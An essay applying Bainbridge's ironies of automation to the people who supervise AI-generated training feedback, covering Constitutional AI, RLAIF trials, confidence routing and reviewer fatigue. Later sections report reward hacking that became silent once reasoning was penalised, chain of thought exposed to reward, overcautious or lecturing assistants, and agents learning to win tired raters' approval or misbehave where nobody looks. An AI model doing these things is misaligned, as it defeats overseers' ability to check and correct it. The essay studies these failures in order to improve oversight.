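# Ironies of automation and the human supervision of AI-generated training feedback

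## How AI came to give training feedback, and what work is left to people

Training feedback consists of judgments about a language model's outputs that a developer uses to train the model further. At first people supplied these judgments. Since 2022 developers have given part of the work to other AI models, while people write the rules, take some of the difficult cases and check samples. Factories and cockpits went through a similar change decades earlier, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that such automation leaves people with the hardest work and takes away the practice that prepares them for it. Whether her argument holds for the people who supervise AI-generated feedback depends first on their daily work, and developers have published little about it.

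### Preference comparisons and the reward model

A language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous body of writing. At that stage, it may well answer a question with more questions, or with something offensive. To turn it into an assistant, a developer needs a signal of which answers are good. People could write good answers by hand, but Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that picking the best answer from a group is much easier than writing one. Developers therefore use preference comparisons, in which a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Raters are usually contractors or crowd workers.

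The standard way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps:

1. The model generates answers, and raters compare them.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score.
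3. The developer adjusts the original model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Developers then repeat the cycle, because the improved model produces new kinds of answers.

A short formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices in the second step. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

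P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. If one response leads by one point, the chance that a rater prefers it is 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

The reward model already automates part of the feedback. Raters typically supply tens of thousands of comparisons, and the reward model then scores answers by itself. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted this about the existing method in *Constitutional AI* before replacing some of the raters too.

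### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. Human guidance on harm came instead from 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution, and a handful of worked examples.

The first stage was self-critique. The researchers took an assistant trained only to be helpful, which therefore complied with harmful requests, and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In one example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant names an app. The researchers then told the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The rewritten answer advises against the intrusion and mentions legal trouble. They sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle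 at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision still removed most of the harmful content.

The second stage produced preference comparisons. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model, called an AI labeler, received the pair as a multiple-choice question with one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Bai and colleagues recorded the probability the labeler gave each option rather than only its choice. They found these probabilities reasonably well calibrated, meaning that cases labeled with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. This matters for any plan to send only the doubtful cases to people. However, when the labeler reasoned step by step before choosing, which made large models better at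 the task, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and were no longer a useful measure of doubt. The researchers therefore forced them into the range from 40 to 60 percent.

People still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI supplied about 57 percent. People also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the bait prompts. Crowd workers then compared the trained models about 18,400 times and found those trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues warned that reducing the need for human feedback could make it easier for developers to release systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

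Their experiment changed several things at once, so it could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline without either kind of training 71 percent of the time, and preferred the model trained on human labels to the same baseline 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Evaluators judged 88 percent of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

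These results come from models several generations old and are now mostly of historical interest, but two details of the Google study still matter for supervision. The researchers measured how well AI labels for summaries agreed with human ones only on examples where raters had expressed a strong preference, so the measurement leaves out close calls. They also tried a variant with no reward model, in which an AI labeler scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training. It worked as well or better, but it leaves no finished set of comparisons to inspect before training, so a reviewer would have to sample scores from the run itself.

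### What developers disclose now

AI comparisons under written principles are still used. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution was a list of separate principles in 2022 and is now a long text that explains Anthropic's reasons, on the theory that a model will handle unfamiliar situations better if it has the reasons as well as the rules.

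Human comparisons have not disappeared either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, briefly mentions crowd workers, who still do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing," but gives no numbers. Developers also publish summaries of training data for the European Union. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning among the training texts, but does not indicate who or what made the judgments. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three earlier OpenAI models as sources of synthetic data, along with specialized internal and third-party models, and separately mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals. It has no breakdown of human and AI feedback.

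So an outsider cannot tell from either summary what share of comparisons people still make, how many raters make them, or whether those raters see an ordinary mix of cases or a selection of difficult ones. The last of these gaps matters most for Bainbridge's argument, because it depends on which cases people stop seeing.

Skywork AI, a developer of open reward models, collected 40 million preference pairs and selected 26 million of them for training (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). The first stage covered roughly a million pairs. Human annotators checked a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and AI labelers handled the rest, using similar human-checked cases as examples. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no human annotation.

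At Skywork, AI labelers handled the pairs chosen to address the reward model's weaknesses. After each round, Liu and colleagues tested the model on the gold set and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. If the model gave the correct answer a probability p of 50 percent or less, they fetched eight similar pairs. Above that, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair the model got right with 90 percent confidence brought in only one. People supplied the standard against which the developer measured everything else, but the hard cases were not reserved for them. Giving AI the easy work and people the rest is therefore a common picture of the process but only one design among several. The protocol also let annotators consult search engines and AI assistants if they made the final judgment themselves, so some of the people who set the standard already work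 with AI help. Liu and colleagues still count the result as human annotation.

### The tasks that remain, and who does them

Someone still has to write the principles. In the 2022 experiment, each of the 16 principles governed about 11,400 AI comparisons on average, so one poorly worded principle could do more damage than any single rater could. For the 2026 constitution, Anthropic sought comments from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models.

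A second task for people is judging the cases the AI labeler is unsure about. Under confidence-based routing, a developer accepts the AI's label when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. The idea is older than AI labelers. Casper and colleagues list uncertain examples among those useful for collecting human feedback, but warn that the usual measures of a model's confidence can be unreliable. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's training summary mentions routing. A later section covers how well it works in measured trials.

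People also spot-check samples of the labels that the AI has already made. Few published accounts describe these checks, but Anthropic's review of the training of Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how little people may read. An AI tool summarized about one and a half million training episodes and flagged recurring or odd behavior for the staff, who looked at the summaries and the underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, roughly one in 3,750, "with a human examining noteworthy claims directly." The review found real problems, such as confident final answers that the model's own reasoning did not support, but a model had already selected much of what people saw.

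Evaluating the finished model was the most clearly human task in the early experiments, but it is now partly automated too. For its behavioral audit of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in which one AI model probed the new model and another scored the results. The starting scenarios came from a largely handwritten list, and experts read hundreds of transcripts across the whole assessment.

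The last task is to stop or correct a run when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the model during internal use and alerts people who can halt its work. The system is meant to detect misconduct by the model rather than bad labels, but the human role is much the same in either case. People have nothing to do for long stretches and then must make a decision that may be urgent.

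Different people do these tasks. Raters compare answers, handle routed cases and do much of the testing, following instructions written by others. The supervising staff, who are the developer's own employees, write the principles, audit the labels and decide what to do about problems. The groups differ partly because the staff select the raters. Casper and colleagues note that in an early project OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers' judgments, so the staff's opinion was the standard from the start.

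Two episodes from the Constitutional AI work show how the jobs differ. In an earlier project, Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant avoided sensitive questions of all sorts. Each rater had followed the instruction to pick the more harmless answer. The researchers were the ones who noticed the labels' overall effect, and they changed the instructions for later tests. Later, models trained too long on AI feedback lectured people or padded their answers with assurances that the reader was "valid, valued, and cared for." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

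To spot faults like these, supervising staff need a sense of what ordinary good answers look like, and it is unclear how they develop it. If they develop it by labeling many cases, automation directly threatens their skill. If they never did much labeling, raters are the ones who lose practice on routine cases, and the developer must ask how much it depends on the raters' skill.

### Fifty raters, before and after

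Suppose 50 raters share 100,000 comparisons, or 2,000 each. The developer then brings in an AI labeler and accepts its label on the 90 percent of cases where its confidence is highest. The raters get the other 10,000, or 200 each. If we call those cases hard and the rest routine, and assume the hard ones were spread evenly before the change, each rater used to judge 200 hard cases and 1,800 routine ones, and now judges only the 200 hard ones.

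| Per rater | Before | After, with all 50 raters | After, with 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Routine cases | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Hard cases as a share of the work | 10% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer keeps all 50 raters, each of them judges the same number of hard cases as before and loses only routine ones. Any harm to a rater's judgment must then come from missing the 1,800 routine comparisons, or from judging hard cases without routine ones in between. If people learn only from hard cases, this column gives no reason for concern.

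A developer that wants to save money may prefer the last column. Each of the five remaining raters would see ten times as many hard cases as before, but the other 45 would get no practice. The developer would notice their absence only if the AI labeler failed and they were needed again. The volume of work may also grow, because a developer that pays a tenth of the price per label could collect a million comparisons. If it sent a tenth of them to people, all 50 raters could stay employed at the original 2,000 comparisons each, all of them hard cases.

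"Hard" here means hard for the AI labeler, not necessarily for a person. Some of the 200 cases may look obvious to a rater, and some of the 90,000 that the AI labeled with confidence will be wrong. If 2 percent of those labels are wrong, no rater will see the 1,800 mistakes unless the developer adds spot checks. A 1 percent sample would give each rater another 18 comparisons to review, and a rater would come across a mistake in about one of every three batches of that size.

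## The case that Bainbridge's ironies apply to AI feedback

When a developer hands the routine comparisons to an AI labeler, people are left with whatever it cannot do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, thought that leaving people the leftover tasks was a poor way to design a job. Her paper is mostly about process industries, such as chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

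Bainbridge wrote that designers may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. A designer who automates everything possible also still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the person who has to do them.

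Automation leaves operators with two kinds of task. They monitor the automatic system, and when it goes wrong they call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Bainbridge wrote nothing about language models, so anyone who applies her argument to training feedback must decide which parts of the feedback process correspond to which parts of an industrial plant. The matches in this table are inferences from her descriptions of plants.

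| In the plant | In AI feedback |
|---|---|
| The process, such as a chemical reaction | The model in training and the answers it gives |
| The automatic controller | The AI labeler, and the reward model trained on its labels |
| The operator | Raters who judge routed cases and spot-check labels |
| The supervisor whom the operator calls | Supervising staff |
| The alarm | Low confidence from the labeler, or a warning from another AI model that monitors the training |
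| The takeover | Relabeling cases by hand, rewriting a principle or stopping the run |

The takeover is the loosest match. A plant operator who takes over works the same valves that the controller was moving. A rater who receives a routed case does the labeler's job for that one case, which is fairly close. But if a fault runs through a collection like Skywork's 26 million pairs, nobody will relabel them all by hand. The supervising staff have to work out what is wrong with the labels and change the principles or the method. So Bainbridge's argument may hold for raters and fail for staff, or the reverse.

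### Skill without practice

Bainbridge first considered what happens when an operator has to take over from an automated system. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a plant smoothly from one steady output to another with few adjustments, while beginners made the output swing above and below the target. These physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Inexperienced operators also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And they take over only when something is already wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual.

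Labeling involves almost no physical skill, but Bainbridge made a similar argument about diagnosis. To find a new strategy in an unusual situation, an operator needs to know how the process behaves. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and she asked readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and then forgotten. She also argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so those who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand or remember much of it.

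In AI feedback, the equivalent would be a sense of how answers usually go wrong, such as which confident claims need checking or when a refusal is evasive. Raters presumably build up this sense over many comparisons and lose some of it when an AI labeler takes over most of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) offers some support for the first of these claims, citing earlier work on "criteria drift," in which annotators refine their standards as they work. The paper treats drift as a problem because a benchmark becomes unreliable if its standard changes. But drift also supports Bainbridge's argument, because it suggests that people partly discover what they think a good answer is by judging answers. Someone who starts with a written guideline and a few hundred unusual cases might never form the same standard.

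The second half is shakier, because Bainbridge's operators got feedback from the plant, such as whether the temperature rose. A rater who compares two essays may never find out whether the choice was right. If this kind of knowledge needs feedback, 1,800 routine comparisons may have taught a rater less than the same hours at the controls taught an operator, and the rater would have less to lose. Studies of skill decay, which a later section covers, are a better guide here than the analogy.

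In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge also reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills," which later generations could not be expected to have. By the same reasoning, human checks on AI labelers may work better now than they will later. Some of the people who write principles and audit labels today presumably worked with human comparisons before AI labels existed. The Anthropic researchers who rewrote principles to stop their models from lecturing people had already seen human raters' labels produce an evasive assistant. Someone hired in 2028 would start with AI labels already in place, so a developer that tests its reviewers now and finds them good learns little about their successors. Generations may also be much shorter in this work, since a contract rater can come and go within months.

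### A current picture of the process

Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for an operator's knowledge of what a plant is currently doing, as distinct from general knowledge of how it works. Working storage consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system lacks this knowledge and has to act on minimal information.

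The nearest counterpart in training is the rater's sense of how the model has been behaving lately. After reading 2,000 ordinary comparisons, a rater has a rough idea of how long the answers now run, how often the model refuses and which stock phrases it has started using. If raters see only the cases routed to them because the labeler was uncertain, they cannot tell from those cases whether a strange answer is typical or rare. This too is an inference, but *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes a similar loss among people who use AI to produce their work. As they shift from producing to evaluating, they become less aware of their working environment, and evaluation then takes more mental effort.

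The same paper argues that automation in practice tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Bainbridge had written that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If that is right, the column for all 50 raters in the earlier table is less reassuring than it looked. Each rater still judges the same number of hard cases, but without the routine cases that had supplied the background for judging them.

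The analogy is weaker on timing. Bainbridge was thinking of plants where an operator has minutes or seconds to act. A rater can usually put a case aside, and staff can often pause a training run and spend a week reading. Bainbridge granted that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers." They can rebuild their picture of what is happening, provided they learn that it is out of date.

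### Who notices when the alarm is broken

Monitoring is also difficult, though it sounds easier than taking over. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asked who notices when the alarm stops working. Operators won't watch a system closely if it has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a classic way to enforce attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

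With an AI labeler, the alarm is generally another AI judgment, such as the labeler's own low confidence or a second model's review. Recent work gives some reason to expect that these alarms will not go off when they are needed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges on seven public datasets, found that a judge misses defects when it has no access to the evidence for them. When a system acted on the judge's reports automatically, the judge also introduced new defects, and the harm seemed to grow with the degree of automation.

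*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report, because their instructions direct them to something else. The paper calls this a new irony. People automate perception to catch hazards, the instruction causes the system to omit the unexpected hazard, and the person who trusts the system is least equipped to notice. The argument extends easily to AI labelers, although the paper does not extend it to them. In Anthropic's 2022 method, the labeler received one principle at a time. If neither answer in a pair breaks that principle but one contains a dangerous error of another kind, the labeler may choose with high confidence, and under confidence-based routing no person would see the pair.

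Spot checks have the same weakness as the operator's log. A reviewer can open every sampled label and click "agree" without examining it, and the records will still show a complete review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes this observation about people who work with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), who may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgment. A later section reports how many planted errors reviewers catch in experiments.

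Something close to Bainbridge's broken alarm has already happened in training. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Safety researchers want developers to keep this text away from the reward signal, because a model that is rewarded or penalized for it may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of describing what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the CoT to the reward signal in about 8 percent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

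Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the error. With 8 percent of episodes affected, a sample of 100 would contain eight faulty ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 4,000. But the reader would have needed to know that exposed reasoning counted as a fault. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this error. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

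Neither error was an incorrect label. Redwood Research says Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its risk assessment, so the lapse may not be typical of its more central checks. Still, a few hours of reading would have exposed the larger error, and nobody did that reading for several models in a row.

### Checking a machine that judges better

Bainbridge thought that a "more serious irony" remained even if the reviewer stays alert. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the designer can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster, weighs more dimensions and applies more exact criteria than a person can, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. Operators can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable.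 But if the company automated because human judgment was inadequate, operators have no good grounds for rejecting a decision they dislike, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

How far this applies to AI feedback depends on why the developer wanted an AI labeler. If it was to save money, a person with enough time can still check a label. If the developer switched because raters could no longer follow answers such as long proofs or large programs, the reviewer is in the position Bainbridge described.

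Many comparisons fit neither description, because they ask for a preference. Raters may have to decide which of two condolence letters is kinder, or how blunt a piece of medical advice should be. Bainbridge assumed that a process has a correct course and that the machine finds it better than the operator does. But when the developer wants to know what people prefer, people set the standard, and an AI labeler that keeps disagreeing with them fails it, whatever its other abilities. Reviewers can then do the task, but they must hold on to their own opinions after seeing the AI's. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, stresses how hard it is to help judges who can see the output of an AI system known to be usually but not always right.

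Developers can also have people define general rules instead of labeling single items, which is how Patel describes the shift in human oversight under AI feedback. This role is close to Bainbridge's meta-level. Staff no longer have to check each decision, but they have to foresee from a rule's wording what thousands of labels will look like. Bainbridge's account of how knowledge develops implies that people who have judged many cases themselves can do this best.

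### Faults that automatic control hides

A controller that keeps the water level in a tank constant can hide a slow leak. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet further, so the level gauge reads normal until the valve can open no more, and by then the leak is large. Bainbridge warned more generally that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control.

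*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes something similar in a training run at Google. The run included a penalty meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, or reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but solves nothing. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

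Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone monitoring only those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the drop.

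If the telltale features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, while the vocabulary that might have revealed them shrank by more than half.

The comparison with the tank is an inference and isn't exact. Bainbridge's controller hides a fault by compensating for it, so the plant does hold its level for a while. In Google's run, nothing compensated for the shortcuts. Training discouraged the model from mentioning them, and they became more common. In both cases, the person monitoring the system sees a reassuring number while the underlying condition gets worse.

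More simply, an AI labeler's consistency can hide its faults. Patel notes that people often describe human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. When human raters disagree a great deal, staff can see that an instruction is unclear. An AI labeler that misapplies a principle is likely to misapply it in the same way across thousands of pairs, so the labels look clean and the reward model fits them easily. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously," but the failures of a consistent labeler working from a flawed principle are hard to notice.

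### The cost of success

Operators get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it if alarms go off throughout the day, but hardly any if alarms almost never go off. Bainbridge therefore ended her discussion of takeover with what she called perhaps the final irony. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training."

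With the labeler handling 90 percent of the work, each of the fifty raters still had 200 comparisons to judge. If a better labeler handled 99 percent, each would have 20, and at 99.9 percent, two. The cost of keeping fifty people competent would not fall with the number of cases, and might rise, because the work would no longer give them practice. The developer would have to spend the most per human judgment when those judgments seemed least necessary. A manager could reasonably ask whether the developer will ever need those fifty people, and Bainbridge's argument has force only if rare failures still happen and matter.

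Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought that skill matters to people, and that operators who know they can take over adequately are better off than those who doubt it. Without that confidence, the job is "very boring but very responsible," with no chance to acquire the qualities it requires. Raters can't easily take manual control as those operators did, because they work on whatever cases the developer's software gives them. Raters paid by the task also have a reason to hurry.

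### Endsley's restatement for AI

Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's warnings, then forty years old, apply equally to AI. Mica Endsley is an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, best known for work on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In her view, automation causes trouble because people who used to act now watch instead, whether programmers wrote the system's rules or the system learned them from data. She expects the problems to last as long as people have to make up for the system's deficiencies.

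Endsley calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Her evidence comes mainly from aviation, power grids and other industrial settings. One review she cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said people who monitor AI struggle to stay focused, especially when the system is working well.

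She then added five ironies particular to AI. The first was that AI "is still not that intelligent," and she described the ChatGPT of early 2023 as an excellent mimic that could only rephrase what it had absorbed. That description does not fit later models. By her account, the other four ironies get worse as AI improves. People find a more capable system harder to understand and compensate less well for its shortcomings. Its biases are also harder to see, and its fluent language removes the cues that people normally use to decide how far to trust a source.

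Endsley points out that AI systems change over time, so a person's idea of where a system goes wrong can become outdated without the person knowing. A developer that switches to a newer labeling model would immediately put the people who review its AI labels in that position. She also reports that people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for information with that recommendation in mind. Reviewers who spot-check labels are open to this whenever they see the AI's choice first.

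People also judge their own awareness badly. Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how well people were following a situation and how well they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. A developer that asks its reviewers whether they are still paying attention should therefore give their answers little weight.

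Endsley argues more firmly than Bainbridge that people who cannot perform a complex cognitive task themselves are severely handicapped in detecting when an AI performs it badly, as well as in taking it over. If so, keeping raters away from routine cases would damage both their spot checks and their ability to take over in an emergency. She also acknowledged that relatively little research existed on how AI affects people's skills, so in 2023 her claim rested largely on evidence from older kinds of automation.

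*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which restates Bainbridge's ironies for current AI, draws on Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the required oversight, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem safer than they are.

### Tired approval as training data

An inattentive plant operator can fail to correct the controller but does not retrain it. With a language model, the supervisor's judgments can go back into the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, build a feedback loop out of this. Their main subject is the ordinary user of an AI agent, who gives it a task and must then approve its plans and actions as it goes along. The loop runs as follows:

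1. The agent asks for permission again and again. Most requests are fine, and the user stops reading them closely, a condition known as approval fatigue.
2. An alert user might have examined a plan and withheld approval. The tired one approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently.
3. The developer gathers signals such as approvals, completed tasks and the absence of complaints, and treats them as evidence of success.
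4. Training on these signals makes the agent better at winning approval. It produces confident summaries, causes less friction and presents simplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. Users then see output that invites even less scrutiny, and their judgment weakens further.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct actions that someone has properly examined. Mitchell and colleagues write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They see a related danger in agents that learn which failures people tend to catch, since such an agent could misbehave only where nobody looks.

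The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much fatigue the fourth step requires. Suppose raters compare a correct answer full of qualifications with a smooth but wrong one. With invented figures, attentive raters choose the correct answer 80 percent of the time and tired raters 40 percent. If every judgment is attentive, the reward model learns to score the correct answer about 1.4 points higher. If half the judgments are tired, the correct answer wins 60 percent of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.4 points. The lead disappears when three-quarters are tired, and beyond that point training rewards the smooth answer. Occasional fatigue therefore weakens the preference for the correct answer without reversing it. The problem is more serious if smoother answers make raters less attentive, because the share of tired judgments then rises with each round of training.

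Mitchell and colleagues say very little about AI feedback. They bring it up when answering the objection that preference-based training will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that users prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it lowers their guard, so training on the preferences of worn-out raters would produce systems that reward the conditions under which they are poorly overseen. They then add one sentence on the economic shift toward RLAIF and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They say this shift further weakens the idea that human feedback can keep providing a reliable correction, but they don't explain how.

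An AI labeler doesn't get tired, but AI feedback still depends on human judgments at a few points, and each one now counts for more. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* describes a "Rubber-Stamp Effect" that can occur at these points, in which people under time pressure tend to trust the AI's proposed judgment instead of examining it. When a developer uses their approvals to train or calibrate an AI judge, the errors compound.

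If an annotator approved a wrong label in Skywork's human-checked examples, the labelers could repeat the mistake on similar pairs. If the same mistake got into the test set, the reward model would score well for reproducing it. Liu and colleagues report no such failure.

The loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and support its steps with separate studies, including some on approval fatigue and on people's liking for flattering models. They don't follow one system through successive rounds of training. For the loop to occur in AI feedback, reviewers must see AI output before they decide and become less attentive because it is usually right, and the developer must train or calibrate on what they approve. Skywork's annotators could consult AI assistants, and their labels went back into training, but we don't know whether they became less attentive.

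## The case for giving AI the routine labels and people the hard ones

Liu and colleagues report that a team of fewer than 20 annotators at Skywork produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. Even at the faster rate, the team would have needed more than 160 years to label the 26 million pairs used in training. Supporters of AI labeling argue from this kind of arithmetic that people can read only a tiny share of the feedback a model learns from, so a developer should show them the cases where human judgment improves the result.

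AI labels are also cheaper than human labels. Liu and colleagues estimate 10 to 70 cents for each human-labeled pair, so human labels for the whole set would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three human annotators cost 6.3 yuan per pair, while AI labels cost 0.35 yuan per prompt. At Skywork, AI models also judged math and programming answers more reliably than the annotators, who could not be experts in every kind of problem.

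Bai and colleagues had made a similar case for Constitutional AI in 2022. They thought AI supervision would let people focus on a small amount of careful guidance that others could read, such as a list of principles. They also thought people and AI might supervise better together than either could alone, and they wanted methods that would still work once models matched or exceeded people at more tasks.

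Google DeepMind calls its version of this program amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, even when it is more capable than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep people involved. AI abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on some cases. People are also more accurate by definition when the question is what people want. And a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, so developers need a check that doesn't depend on trusting it.

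This division of labor addresses two of Bainbridge's complaints. The tasks left to people are not arbitrary if the developer has measured where people do better. Confidence-based routing also spares people the impossible task of checking a machine that judges better than they do, provided the developer can find the cases on which the machine does worse and send people only those.

### A trial on 1,918 sentences

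Jain and colleagues tested whether a developer can do this. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked whether each sentence was accurate. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

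The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They worked without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average.

Someone who had to choose between the AI and the human raters would have chosen the AI, which was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. A single rater was right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority of raters 80.6 percent (an appendix gives 84.7 percent, which is still below the AI).

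But the AI was less accurate than the human raters where its attempts disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638. Combined accuracy was 89.3 percent, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

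At the raters' pace of about 25 sentences an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for every sentence takes about 420 hours. Rating only the 280 sentences takes about 60 hours, if raters don't slow down on harder material.

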